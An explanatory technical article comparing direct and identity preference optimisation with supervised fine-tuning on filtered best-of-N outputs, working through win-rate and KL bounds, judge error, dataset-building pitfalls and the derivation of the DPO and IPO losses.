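# Offline preference optimisation compared with supervised fine-tuning on filtered outputs

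## Two ways to train a model on scored answers

A language model first learns, in pretraining, to predict the next token (a word or a piece of a word) in a very large body of text. Post-training, which is all the training after that, turns a model that only continues text into one that answers questions, follows instructions and declines some requests. Much of post-training uses scored answers. A developer collects several answers to a prompt, a person or a program scores them, and the developer uses the scores to determine what the model trains on next.

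Filtered imitation, also known as rejection-sampling fine-tuning, keeps the answers whose scores pass a filter and trains the model to reproduce them. Preference optimisation trains on pairs of answers and raises the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Its best-known form is direct preference optimisation (DPO), which Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues introduced in *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023). Identity preference optimisation (IPO) is similar but uses a different loss. Filtered imitation doesn't use the worse answers, so choosing between the two methods in practice means deciding whether those answers are worth the extra work.

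### The basic terms

A language model assigns a probability to every possible answer to a prompt. Write $x$ for the prompt and $y=(y_1,\dots,y_T)$ for an answer of $T$ tokens. The model produces one token at a time, so the probability of the whole answer is a product:

$$\pi_\theta(y\mid x)=\pi_\theta(y_1\mid x)\cdot\pi_\theta(y_2\mid x,y_1)\cdots\pi_\theta(y_T\mid x,y_{<T}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before position $t$. If the first token of a two-token answer has probability 0.5 and the second 0.8, the answer has probability 0.4. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Post-Training*, treat such a model as a policy, a word from reinforcement learning for a rule that gives each possible action a probability. Here "policy" always means the model in training.

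Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) adjusts $\theta$ to make target answers more probable given their prompts, which is maximum likelihood training. The loss on one target is $-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})$, summed over only the answer's tokens. Raising the probability of the two-token answer from 0.4 to 0.5 lowers its loss from 0.92 to 0.69 nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The added probability has to come from other answers, but the loss does not depend on which ones.

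The judge is whatever scores or compares answers: a person, another language model, an automatic checker that runs unit tests, or a reward model. A reward model is a language model with its output layer changed to return a single number. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, gives the usual construction, which rests on the Bradley–Terry model of comparisons:

$$P(y_1\succ y_2\mid x)=\sigma\big(r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)\big),\qquad \sigma(z)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

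An answer that scores one point above another should win about 73% of comparisons with it. This prediction depends only on the difference between the two scores. Rafailov and colleagues show that adding the same amount to the score of every answer to a prompt leaves the predicted preferences unchanged, even if the amount varies from prompt to prompt. A reward model trained this way therefore ranks answers to the same prompt, but its scores are less reliable for comparing answers to different prompts.

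A preference pair is two answers to the same prompt, one marked chosen and the other rejected. If the prompt asks for a summary of a forum post, the chosen summary might include the poster's question while the rejected one covers only the background. The labels mean only that the chosen answer was judged better than the rejected one, so both may be poor.

The reference model is a frozen copy of the policy from the moment preference training starts. It serves as a fixed point for measuring movement: if the reference model gives an answer probability 0.02 and the policy now gives it 0.04, the log-ratio is $\log 2\approx 0.69$. The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence averages that log-ratio over answers drawn from the policy:

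$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_\theta}\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\right].$$

Reinforcement learning from a reward model usually subtracts a penalty from the reward, equal to a coefficient $\beta$ times the KL divergence between the trained policy and the starting policy. The divergence is zero if the policy hasn't changed. If only two answers are possible and training moves the policy from an even split to 90:10, it is 0.37 nats. Rafailov and colleagues give two reasons for the penalty: the reward model is accurate only near the answers it trained on, and a policy trained without the penalty tends to collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

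Win rate is the share of prompts on which a judge prefers one model's answer to another's. A model whose answer the judge picks on 116 of 200 test prompts has a win rate of 58%. The figure depends on the judge and the judge's instructions as well as the models. When Rafailov and colleagues compared summaries from DPO with summaries from PPO, a reinforcement learning algorithm, people preferred the DPO summary 58% of the time. GPT-4 preferred it 54% of the time when the prompt also asked about concision, and 47% when it asked only which summary better covered the important information.

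### A running example

Later sections return to this example. A developer has 10,000 prompts, samples eight answers to each from the current model and has one judge score all 80,000. One prompt is a customer's question about a late refund, and its eight answers score 2.1, 1.8, 1.7, 0.9, 0.4, 0.3, −0.6 and −1.9.

Filtered imitation keeps the answer that scored 2.1, the best of eight, and discards the other seven. A preference method keeps the answers that scored 2.1 and −1.9 and discards six. Over the whole set, imitation trains on 10,000 answers, while preference training uses 10,000 pairs, or 20,000 answers. Both methods require the same amount of sampling and judging.

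Neither method makes much use of the scores themselves. Standard DPO gives a pair the same label whether its scores differ by 4.0 or 0.2. SFT treats the best of eight good answers the same as the best of eight bad ones.

The counts change if the judge is a checker that returns only right or wrong, because imitation then needs at least one right answer among the eight, while a pair needs a right one and a wrong one. If each answer were right with probability 0.9, independently of the others, almost all 10,000 prompts would supply an imitation target, but only about 5,700 would supply a pair, since $1-0.9^8\approx 0.57$. If the probability were 0.1, both methods would be able to use the same 5,700 or so prompts. Real prompts vary in difficulty, which lowers these counts. *Distillation, Self-Training, and the Fragility of Learned Chemical Reasoning* (2026) reports 28,747 pairs for a model with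 8 billion parameters and 12,079 for a far more accurate one with 27 billion. These figures fit the pattern but are only suggestive, because pair counts also depend on the number of prompts and samples.

### Where the answers come from, and when

The answers in the example come from the model itself. They could also come from a stronger teacher or from a fixed public dataset.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a family of open models from the Allen Institute for AI, takes its chosen answers from a teacher, a Qwen3 model with 32 billion parameters, and its rejected answers from a Qwen3 model with 0.6 billion. It relies on the difference in size between the two models instead of a judge's score. The dialogue experiment of Rafailov and colleagues used Anthropic's public Helpful and Harmless dataset, which has 170,000 dialogues, each ending in two answers from an unidentified model and a person's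 choice between them. For safety training, *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) tried pairs from mixed sources, with human-written refusals as the chosen answers and the model's own answers as the rejected ones. It settled on chosen answers that the model itself produced when a system prompt told it to refuse.

When to sample the answers is a separate decision. Offline training draws all 80,000 answers once. An iterative schedule might split the prompts into four rounds of 2,500 and sample answers for each round from the newest version of the model. Online training samples fresh answers at every step. Zhao and colleagues warn against confusing offline and online, which describe whether the dataset stays fixed, with on-policy and off-policy, which describe whose answers the model trains on. The answers in the running example are on-policy when training begins and drift off-policy as the model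 changes. On-policy answers show the model the mistakes it actually makes, while off-policy answers can show it behaviour that it would almost never produce unaided.

Filtered imitation can follow any of these schedules, not only a single offline pass. *Beyond Reasoning* (2026), a study of factual question answering, ran it for up to 15 rounds. In each round, the current model gave five answers per question, and one correct answer, picked at random, became the target. The study's DPO arm took its chosen answers from the dataset's answer key and used the most common wrong answer among 16 samples from the base model as the rejected one. The two arms differ in loss, source of answers and schedule, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of the rejected answers.

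### How the two methods got here

Both methods developed alongside reinforcement learning from human feedback. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained agents to play Atari games from people's choices between clips of play, and in 2022 OpenAI's InstructGPT made a three-step recipe standard for language models: SFT, then a reward model, then reinforcement learning against it. Filtered imitation was the simple early alternative, and Lambert lists WebGPT and Llama 2 Chat among the models that used it. DPO, published in May 2023, removed the separate reward model and the reinforcement learning loop. It became well known only that autumn, through models such as Zephyr-Beta and Tülu 2, which used a lower learning rate. Variants followed quickly, among them IPO, meant to curb overfitting, and ORPO and SimPO, which need no reference model. According to *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey* (Lambert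 and Timbers, 2026), open recipes in 2024 used SFT, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with a checker as judge. In 2025 DeepSeek R1 relied mainly on large-scale reinforcement learning, though it also used filtered imitation, on about 800,000 samples, midway through its pipeline. The large pipelines of 2026, such as those in *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) and *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026), train specialist models and merge them by on-policy distillation, in which a student model writes the answers and its teachers' probabilities serve as the training signal. Lambert, in *Lecture 6* of a course on post-training, calls DPO "a path to a good/solid model, but not to the best model". Some recent pipelines still use it. *Nemotron 3 Nano Omni* (2026) describes a stage before reinforcement learning that combines DPO with a second loss on single answers, and *Limite 1B* (2026) describes one epoch of offline DPO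 after distillation.

### Instead of imitation, or after it

"DPO improved on SFT" can mean at least two things. One is that two copies of the same starting model were trained separately, one with DPO and the other with SFT on filtered outputs, and the DPO copy scored higher. The other is that a model had already been trained with SFT, and DPO then raised its score further. The first comparison is relevant to someone who can run only one training stage, and the second to someone deciding whether to add DPO after SFT. A third comparison tests whether the SFT stage is still worth running if DPO is used.

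| Question | Run | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Does DPO beat filtered imitation? | start → DPO | start → imitation |
| Does DPO add anything after imitation? | start → imitation → DPO | start → imitation |
| Does imitation add anything before DPO? | start → imitation → DPO | start → DPO |

The original DPO paper contains two designs that are commonly confused, DPO instead of imitation and DPO after imitation. Rafailov and colleagues trained an imitation model, "Preferred-FT", on the chosen answers alone. In their summarisation experiment, Preferred-FT and DPO started from the same fine-tuned GPT-J model, so DPO ran instead of imitation. For dialogue, no fine-tuned model was available, so they ran Preferred-FT on a raw Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters and used the result as the starting point and reference model for DPO. A lead over Preferred-FT in that experiment therefore does not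 show how DPO would have done from the raw model.

The chemistry study ran the third comparison. Its full pipeline takes a first-stage model through filtered imitation and then DPO. In an ablation, skipping filtered imitation lowered the 8-billion-parameter model's score by 5.7 points and the 27-billion-parameter model's by 0.8, so the effect can depend heavily on the model. The ablation doesn't answer the first two questions, because both arms end with DPO.

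### Why the choice matters

Preference training takes more compute, memory and tuning than imitation on the same scored answers. It processes two answers per prompt instead of one. A simple implementation also runs the reference model alongside the policy, which doubles memory use, though Lambert notes that computing the reference model's log-probabilities once, in advance, cuts the peak by half. The extra tuning is harder to avoid than the extra memory. Filtered imitation can run in an existing SFT setup, usually with settings close to those already in use, whereas DPO adds $\beta$ and is sensitive to the learning rate. Published values of $\beta$ are of limited help because papers can apply it differently. *Index SLM Technical Report* gives $\beta=0.1$ and *Limite 1B* gives $\beta=5$, but the latter applies $\beta$ to an average over tokens instead of a sum. For two answers of 500 tokens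 each, $\beta=5$ on the average is equivalent to $\beta=0.01$ on the sum, a tenth of the Index SLM value.

Many developers accept these drawbacks and publish their pipelines without reporting the obvious control, SFT on the chosen answers. Without that control, readers can't tell whether the rejected answers contributed to a gain over the starting model, because good chosen answers alone might have produced it. Developers often offer a plausible argument instead. *Index SLM Technical Report*, for instance, justifies its DPO stage of more than 100,000 pairs partly by arguing that an open-ended writing task rarely has one best answer, so a model should learn relative quality rather than copy a single target. This is reasonable, but imitating several good answers per prompt would meet part of the same need. Lambert also judges the choice of preference algorithm to be far less important than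 the starting model and the data, which is another reason to hold both fixed before attributing a gain to the loss function.

*Olmo 3* does include the control. SFT on the chosen answers made the model worse, while DPO on the pairs improved it. The developers suspect that the chosen answers were weaker than data the model had already trained on. However, those answers came from another model and were not the best of the policy's own samples. The result therefore applies to imitating another model whose answers add little to earlier training, and the 10,000 best-of-eight answers in the running example would need a separate test.

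## How to build the imitation baseline

*LLMs as High-Dimensional Nonlinear Autoregressive Models with Attention* (Krishnamurthy, 2026) lists filtered imitation alongside DPO and reinforcement learning as a standard way to align a language model. The developer samples answers, scores them, filters them, removes duplicates, balances the prompts and fine-tunes. Most of these steps involve a choice that can change the result, so the method is easy to do badly, and beating a careless version of it is very weak evidence that DPO is better.

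### From samples to a trained model

The developer first draws N answers to each prompt from the current model, usually at temperature 1, which leaves the model's probabilities unchanged. A lower temperature makes the answers more alike, so the best of them is barely better than the rest. A larger N yields better answers but requires proportionally more sampling and judging, and it gives the judge more chances to be wrong. Sessa, Dadashi and colleagues (2024) warn in *BOND* that too large an N eventually over-optimises the reward model, so the selected answers score well by exploiting its errors.

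Once a judge has scored the answers, the developer chooses a filter. Best-of-N keeps the top answer to each prompt. Every prompt stays in the training set, and the filter only compares answers to the same prompt, which is what reward models do most reliably. But it keeps an answer even when all eight are bad. A threshold avoids this by keeping every answer above a fixed score. With a threshold of 1.5, the refund question in the running example supplies three targets (2.1, 1.8 and 1.7), and a prompt whose best answer scored 0.9 supplies none. But a single threshold compares scores across prompts, so it keeps more answers to prompts on which the reward model happens to score high. If the judge is a checker, the natural filter is to keep all the correct answers or a random few, since the checker doesn't rank them.

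A developer can also set a minimum score for best-of-N. Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Better Reasoning for Generative Recommendation with Semantic IDs*, had a teacher model write several chains of reasoning about each customer's purchase history. They scored each chain by how much it raised the log-probability of the item the customer chose next, and kept the best chain only if its score was above zero. In their ablations, most of the gain came from the ranking and little from the minimum score.

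Duplicates matter mainly when the filter keeps several answers per prompt. A model asked for the capital of France may write the same sentence eight times, and keeping every copy gives that prompt eight times the weight. Removing exact copies fixes this. Removing near copies as well shifts the training set towards rarer phrasings, because an answer's frequency among the samples reflects its probability under the model. This can help preserve variety, but the model then no longer imitates its own filtered distribution, and the formulas below apply only roughly.

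Balancing by difficulty has a larger effect. Suppose a checker scores the 80,000 answers in the running example, and the model solves half of the prompts with probability 0.9 per sample and the other half with probability 0.1. Keeping every correct answer gives about 36,000 targets from the easy prompts and 4,000 from the hard ones, so 90% of the training set covers prompts the model already solves. Keeping at most one correct answer per prompt changes the counts to about 5,000 and 2,850. The developer could also draw 24 more answers for each of the roughly 2,150 hard prompts that had no correct answer. This would take about 52,000 extra samples and raise the number of hard prompts with a target to about 4,830.

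The last step is ordinary SFT on the remaining answers. The learning rate needs tuning, and published values are a poor guide because they vary widely. *Preference learning made easy* (Zhang and Ranganath, 2025) used $5\times10^{-7}$ for a 2.8-billion-parameter model, while *Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* (Zhu, Su and colleagues, 2025) used $5\times10^{-5}$, a hundred times as much, to train a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics. The number of passes over the data also matters, since a model that sees the same single answer to a prompt many times memorises it. The safest approach is to save checkpoints during training and choose among them by win rate on held-out prompts.

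### The ceiling for best-of-N

If the judge is exact, no two answers tie and training reproduces the best-of-N distribution perfectly, the trained model's win rate against the starting model is N/(N+1). Each comparison is then equivalent to drawing N+1 answers from the starting model, with N going to the best-of-N side and one to its opponent. Each answer is equally likely to be the best, and the opponent wins only if its single answer is the best, which has probability 1/(N+1).

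To find the KL divergence, describe each answer by its quantile $u$, the share of the starting model's answers that score below it. For answers from the starting model, $u$ is uniform between 0 and 1. The best of N answers has a quantile below $u$ only if all N do, which has probability $u^N$, so its density is $Nu^{N-1}$. This density is also the factor by which best-of-N multiplies an answer's probability, and the KL divergence is the average of its logarithm:

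$$\mathrm{KL}=\int_0^1 Nu^{N-1}\big(\log N+(N-1)\log u\big)\,du=\log N-\frac{N-1}{N}.$$

The last step holds because $\log u$ averages $-1/N$ under this density. For N = 8, the win rate is 8/9, or 88.9%, and the divergence is 2.08 − 0.875 = 1.20 nats.

| N | Highest win rate against the starting model | Highest KL divergence (nats) | Win rate if the judge orders 75% of pairs correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
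| 2 | 66.7% | 0.19 | about 62% |
| 4 | 80.0% | 0.64 | about 71% |
| 8 | 88.9% | 1.20 | about 78% |
| 16 | 94.1% | 1.84 | about 83% |

Going from 8 samples to 16 doubles the sampling compute and raises the upper bound on the win rate by five points. Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues (2024) proved in *Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* that the KL formula, which researchers often quote as exact, is only an upper bound, as is N/(N+1) for the win rate. Both are close to the true values when the starting model rarely gives the same answer twice.

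Beirami and colleagues also worked out what happens when the developer samples until an answer passes a threshold. If a share $w$ of the starting model's answers pass, the win rate is $1-w/2$ and the KL divergence is $\log(1/w)$. Accepting only the top eighth gives a win rate of 93.8% at 2.08 nats. Best-of-16 gives a slightly higher win rate, 94.1%, at a lower KL divergence, 1.84 nats, but it needs 16 samples for each accepted answer, while the threshold needs eight on average.

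The density $Nu^{N-1}$ never exceeds N, so perfect imitation of best-of-8 makes any answer at most eight times as likely. If the starting model behaves in a certain way once in 10,000 answers, the trained model will do so at most eight times in 10,000. *Tapered Off-Policy REINFORCE* (2025) similarly argues that training without negative examples keeps the policy near the distribution that produced its data, which limits how far it can progress before the developer has to sample again.

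### Why real runs fall short

The table's last column shows the effect of judge error, assuming that answer quality and the judge's errors are both normally distributed and that the judge ranks 75% of pairs correctly. The win rate of best-of-8 on true quality is then at most about 78%. The KL bound stays at 1.20 nats, because the model moves just as far when the judge prefers the wrong answers. An evaluation with the same judge would miss this error and still give a win rate of up to 88.9%.

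Ties also lower the ceiling on the win rate. When the judge is a checker, most comparisons between two fairly good models are ties. If a tie counts as half a win, the win rate is 50% plus half the gain in accuracy. On prompts that the starting model solves nine times in ten, best-of-8 raises accuracy to almost 100% but the win rate to only 55%. On prompts that it solves half the time, the win rate is about 75%, and a larger N cannot raise it above that. Accuracy is therefore the clearer measure with a checker.

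Finally, SFT only approximates its target distribution. Sessa and colleagues trained a T5 model to summarise news articles, with the best-of-8 distribution as the target. They measured how highly the resulting summaries ranked among the starting model's, and SFT on best-of-8 samples did worse than a policy-gradient method with the same target. Zhang and Ranganath, by contrast, found that SFT on preferred answers performed about as well as theory predicted. The two results may be compatible, because imitating the better of two answers moves the model by at most 0.19 nats, against 1.20 for best-of-8, and the smaller change is probably easier to learn.

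### The chosen half of a pair

Preference datasets often contain just two answers per prompt. If both came from the starting model, SFT on the chosen answers imitates best-of-2 sampling, so the trained model's win rate against the starting model cannot exceed two thirds.

The same limit applies if the developer draws eight answers and pairs them at random or forms all 28 possible pairs. For the refund question, the answer that scored 2.1 is chosen in seven of the 28 pairs, the one that scored 1.8 in six, and the one that scored −0.6 in one. The chosen answers average 1.39 across all 28 pairs, compared with 0.59 for all eight answers and 2.1 for the best.

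SFT on the chosen answers from these pairs is a weak control for DPO. Suppose DPO trains on the 28 pairs and wins 75% of comparisons with the starting model. The control could not reach that level however well it was tuned, but SFT on the best of the same eight samples might have matched or exceeded it. If the preference arm had eight answers available, the imitation arm should also choose from all eight. The running example already does this, since its chosen answers are the best of eight.

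Zhang and Ranganath extend the two-thirds result to judges whose preferences are uncertain. Let $a(y)$ be the probability that answer $y$ beats a random answer from the starting model. The win rate that perfect SFT on preferred answers would reach is

$$\tfrac12+2\,\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{Var}_{y}\,a(y)\big],$$

where the variance runs over the starting model's answers to a prompt. With an exact judge and no ties, $a(y)$ is uniform between 0 and 1 and has variance 1/12, which gives two thirds. If the judge picks the better answer with probability 0.8 whatever the gap, the variance is 0.03, and the win rate by that judge's verdicts is only 56%. If all the answers are equally good, the variance is zero and so is the gain.

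They also give a version for any filter, in which the gain over 50% is the covariance between an answer's chance of passing and $a(y)$, divided by the average chance of passing. A stricter filter makes the divisor smaller, so it can produce a larger gain if it still selects for quality.

### What each loss guarantees about win rate

A developer would like a loss function to have two properties, which Zhang and Ranganath call win rate-correspondence and win rate-consistency. The first means that any improvement in the loss also improves the win rate. The second means that a model with the best possible loss also has the highest possible win rate.

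SFT on preferred answers provides neither consistency nor correspondence. Its win rate has a ceiling of two thirds for an exact judge, and a model can lower its SFT loss without winning more often. DPO does better on consistency because its ideal solution achieves the best win rate available for a given distance from the reference model, and that win rate approaches the maximum as the penalty coefficient $\beta$ approaches zero. DPO and IPO both fail on correspondence, partly because their losses cover only the answers in the dataset. A model can learn to order those answers correctly while shifting probability to worse answers outside the dataset.

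Fresh samples don't fully remove the problem. Zhang and Ranganath construct an example with three possible answers, where the starting model gives the best answer only 10% of the time. One trained model still gives the best answer 10% of the time, but makes the second-best answer more likely relative to the worst. Another gives the best answer 80% of the time but puts the other two in the wrong order. The first model has a lower DPO loss (0.51 against 0.78) but also a lower win rate (54% against 67%).

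These guarantees concern the losses and their ideal solutions, which training may not reach. In experiments on the OpenAssistant dataset, SFT came close to its predicted win rate, while DPO with small $\beta$ fell well short of its predicted win rate. Zhang and Ranganath conclude that DPO has the better objective but SFT is easier to optimise. They measured win rates on only 100 prompts, so small differences in their results are unreliable. Neither loss reliably tracks win rate, so it is better to choose checkpoints for both arms by win rate.

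### Imitation as a bound on reinforcement learning

Filtered imitation also has a theoretical justification that doesn't involve pairs. Qin and Springenberg (2025), in *Supervised Fine Tuning on Curated Data is Reinforcement Learning*, show that it maximises a lower bound on the objective of reinforcement learning. Let the reward $R$ be 1 for an answer that passes the filter and 0 otherwise. Reinforcement learning maximises $J(\theta)$, the probability that a new answer from the policy passes. As an average over the starting model's answers, this is

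$$J(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}\,R\right].$$

Every positive number $z$ satisfies $z\ge 1+\log z$. Applying this to the ratio gives

$$J(\theta)\;\ge\;c\cdot\mathbb{E}_{\text{passing }y}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\big]+\text{constant},$$

where $c$ is the share of the starting model's answers that pass. The expectation on the right is the SFT objective on filtered answers, so SFT raises a floor under the policy's success rate.

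The lower bound equals the true success rate at the start of training and falls further below it as the policy moves away from the starting model. For example, suppose a prompt has one right answer. If the starting model gives that answer with probability 0.5 and training raises this to 0.9, the bound is 0.79. If training raises it from 0.1 to 1, the bound is only 0.33. The bound is therefore loosest on hard prompts, where the model has most to learn.

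Qin and Springenberg use a toy problem to explore when the gap matters. One action always succeeds and another succeeds half the time. If the starting policy picks each equally often, two thirds of the successes come from the reliable action. A policy that imitates those successes perfectly picks the reliable action two thirds of the time and succeeds in 83% of attempts, up from 75%. A policy trained with reinforcement learning would learn to pick it every time. Similarly, when a language model's faulty reasoning sometimes leads to the right answer, those outputs pass the filter, and a model trained to imitate them continues to use the faulty reasoning.

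REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient algorithm in reinforcement learning, raises the log-probability of each sampled answer in proportion to its reward. *Understanding Enrichment in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that, for a single training step, if K of N answers earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the REINFORCE gradient equals the filtered SFT gradient multiplied by K/N. Keeping every correct answer therefore weights prompts by their success rate, as REINFORCE does, while keeping one correct answer per prompt gives hard prompts relatively more weight.

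Reweighting the kept answers can tighten the bound. Qin and Springenberg weight each answer by how much more probable it is under a recent copy of the policy than under the reference model, and they limit extreme weights. The method requires a second model in memory. It outperformed plain SFT on the same data and reached 66.7% on the AIME 2024 mathematics test.

*Anchored Supervised Fine-Tuning* examines a simpler scheme that weights each answer by the policy's own probability. After training on 10,000 medical questions with this scheme, the model scored 29.2% on average, compared with 31.4% before training and 33.4% after plain SFT. Adding a KL penalty to stop the policy from drifting raised the score to 42.0%. The training answers came from a dataset, so the gain may differ in size on a model's own filtered samples. Still, if DPO beats plain SFT only narrowly, better weighting of the good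 answers might have closed the gap without any rejected ones.

### Distilling best-of-N

Two methods from 2024 trained a model explicitly to match the best-of-N distribution, so that one sample from it would be as good as the best of N from the original model. In BOND, Sessa and colleagues combined two measures of distance from this target. Minimising the first, the forward KL divergence, is the same as SFT on best-of-N samples. It penalises the policy for missing any answer that best-of-N would give, which tends to spread probability widely. The second, the backward KL divergence, averages over the policy's own samples and penalises answers that best-of-N would rarely give. An equal mix of the two brought the policy close to the target by both measures and achieved about as high a reward as training on the backward divergence alone.

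Sessa and colleagues also show that best-of-N is the exact solution to a reinforcement learning problem with a KL penalty. The reward is essentially the logarithm of an answer's quantile, and the penalty coefficient is 1/(N−1), or about 0.14 for N = 8. Choosing N therefore sets the strength of the penalty. The logarithm falls steeply near zero, so best-of-N is better at avoiding bad answers than at singling out excellent ones.

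Gui, Gârbacea and Veitch proposed the other method, BoNBoN. As Zhang and Ranganath summarise their analysis, the best-of-N distribution trades win rate against KL divergence almost as well as the ideal solution of reinforcement learning from human feedback. The imitation arm therefore has a strong target, and a poor result is more likely to come from the judge, the sample size or the fit than from the target. BOND cannot replace that arm in an offline comparison, because it samples from the policy throughout training.

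### Common faults

The most basic fault is too few correct samples. A prompt with no correct answer among its eight samples is dropped, so the training set underrepresents the problems the model cannot yet solve. Counting the targets by difficulty reveals this gap, which the total can hide. The developer can then draw more samples on the hard prompts or take answers from a stronger model, although the second option makes the experiment a test of imitating a teacher.

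Retraining on prompts the model already solves wastes compute and can do harm. When every answer is good, the variance formula gives no gain in win rate, but SFT still raises the probability of whichever phrasings happened to be sampled. An easy remedy is to drop prompts on which all eight answers passed, though keeping a small share of them may help prevent forgetting.

The same mechanism reduces the diversity of the model's answers. Each pass over a single target per prompt concentrates probability on that target, and repeated rounds of filtering compound the effect. The loss of diversity also limits later training, because filtered imitation gains only from differences in quality among the model's own answers. A developer can detect the loss by counting distinct answers among eight samples per prompt before and after training, or by checking whether the share of prompts with at least one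 correct answer in eight has fallen while single-sample accuracy has risen. Keeping two or three different good answers per prompt slows the loss.

A filter may also favour longer answers. Suppose answers average 300 tokens with a standard deviation of 100, and the judge's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with length. If both are normally distributed, the best-of-8 targets average about 343 tokens, and the model learns to write longer answers whether or not they are better. The developer can detect this before training by comparing the average length of the kept answers with that of all the samples, and can then pick the best answer from those of similar length. A checker can create the opposite bias, because an answer that hits the token limit before reaching a conclusion never passes.

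## How DPO and IPO use the rejected answer

Best-of-eight imitation keeps the best answer and discards the other seven. DPO and IPO also use one of those seven, usually the worst, and lower its probability relative to that of the best. Both losses are derived from the KL-penalised reward objective used in reinforcement learning from human feedback, which has an exact solution, so they need no sampling during training.

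### From a penalised reward to the DPO loss

Written out, the objective is

$$\max_\pi\;\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}\big[r(x,y)\big]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}).$$

To find the best policy, multiply each answer's reference probability by $e^{r/\beta}$ and divide by the total, so that the probabilities sum to one:

$$\pi^*(y\mid x)=\frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta},\qquad Z(x)=\sum_y \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

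Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, give a short proof that $\pi^*$ maximises the objective. Dividing the objective by $\beta$ and rearranging gives $-\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)+\log Z(x)$. Only the first term depends on $\pi$, and it reaches its maximum of zero when $\pi=\pi^*$. With $\beta=0.1$, an answer that scores 0.3 higher than another gains 3 nats relative to it, which multiplies its odds against the other answer by about 20.

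This solution is hard to use directly because $Z(x)$ is a sum over every possible answer. Rafailov and colleagues avoid computing it by solving for the reward instead:

$$r(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}+\beta\log Z(x).$$

The $Z(x)$ terms cancel in the Bradley–Terry model, which uses only the difference between two rewards. Write $y_w$ for the chosen answer and $y_l$ for the rejected one (the winner and the loser), and define the margin as

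$$h_\theta=\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)}-\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}.$$

For the optimal policy, the probability that the judge prefers $y_w$ is $\sigma(\beta h)$. DPO puts the policy in training in place of the optimal one and maximises the likelihood of the labels:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\log\sigma(\beta h_\theta).$$

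This is the standard loss for a reward model, with $\beta$ times the policy's log-ratio as the reward. The margin starts at zero, so the loss starts at $\log 2\approx0.69$. If training doubles the chosen answer's probability and halves the rejected one's, the margin becomes 1.39 nats, and the loss at $\beta=0.1$ falls to 0.63.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues show that DPO and reinforcement learning have the same optimum even if real preferences don't follow the Bradley–Terry model, provided that a best-fitting reward exists. No such reward exists when one answer always beats another, because widening the gap between their rewards always improves the fit. IPO was a response to this case.

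### The gradient compared with SFT

For one prompt, the gradients of the two losses are

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{SFT}}=-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x),$$

$$\nabla\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}=-\beta\,\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)\,\big[\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)-\nabla\log\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)\big].$$

DPO adds a weight, $\sigma(-\beta h_\theta)$, and a term that lowers the rejected answer's probability to the supervised fine-tuning gradient. The weight starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin $h_\theta$ grows. At $\beta=0.1$, it is 0.27 at a margin of 10 nats and 0.05 at 30 nats, so training concentrates on pairs whose margin is still small or negative. Rafailov and colleagues found that removing the weight could cause the model to degenerate.

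The weight depends on how far the policy has moved from the reference model, so it can shrink while the policy still prefers the rejected answer. Suppose the reference model favours the rejected answer by 20 nats and training shifts the policy 10 nats towards the chosen one. The policy still favours the rejected answer by 10 nats, but the weight has nearly halved. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* calls this premature satisfaction. It follows from the objective, which is designed to keep the policy close to the reference model, so it is a problem only if the reference model is badly wrong about the pair.

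The term for the rejected answer can dominate the update. Raising the preferred answer's probability from 0.40 to 0.45 adds 0.12 nats to the margin, while lowering the rejected answer's from 0.10 to 0.05 adds 0.69. *Rethinking DPO* (Cho, Oh and colleagues, 2025) shows that the slope of the loss with respect to the rejected answer's probability includes a factor of one over that probability, so each further reduction counts more as the rejected answer becomes rarer.

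### How IPO limits the margin

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues treat DPO as one of a family of methods that maximise the average of some function $\Psi$ of the preference probability, minus a KL penalty with coefficient $\tau$. DPO corresponds to the log-odds, $\Psi(q)=\log\frac{q}{1-q}$, which has no upper limit. Raising a preference probability from 99% to 99.33% therefore counts as much as raising one from 50% to 60%.

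IPO uses the identity function, $\Psi(q)=q$, which gives the method its name. The reward for an answer is then $p(y\succ\mu)$, its chance of beating a random answer from $\mu$, the distribution that supplied the pairs. The closed-form solution above still applies with this reward, and taking the ratio of two answers' probabilities gives the ideal margin between them:

$$h^*(y,y')=\frac{p(y\succ\mu)-p(y'\succ\mu)}{\tau}.$$

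A difference between two probabilities cannot exceed one, so the ideal margin cannot exceed $1/\tau$.

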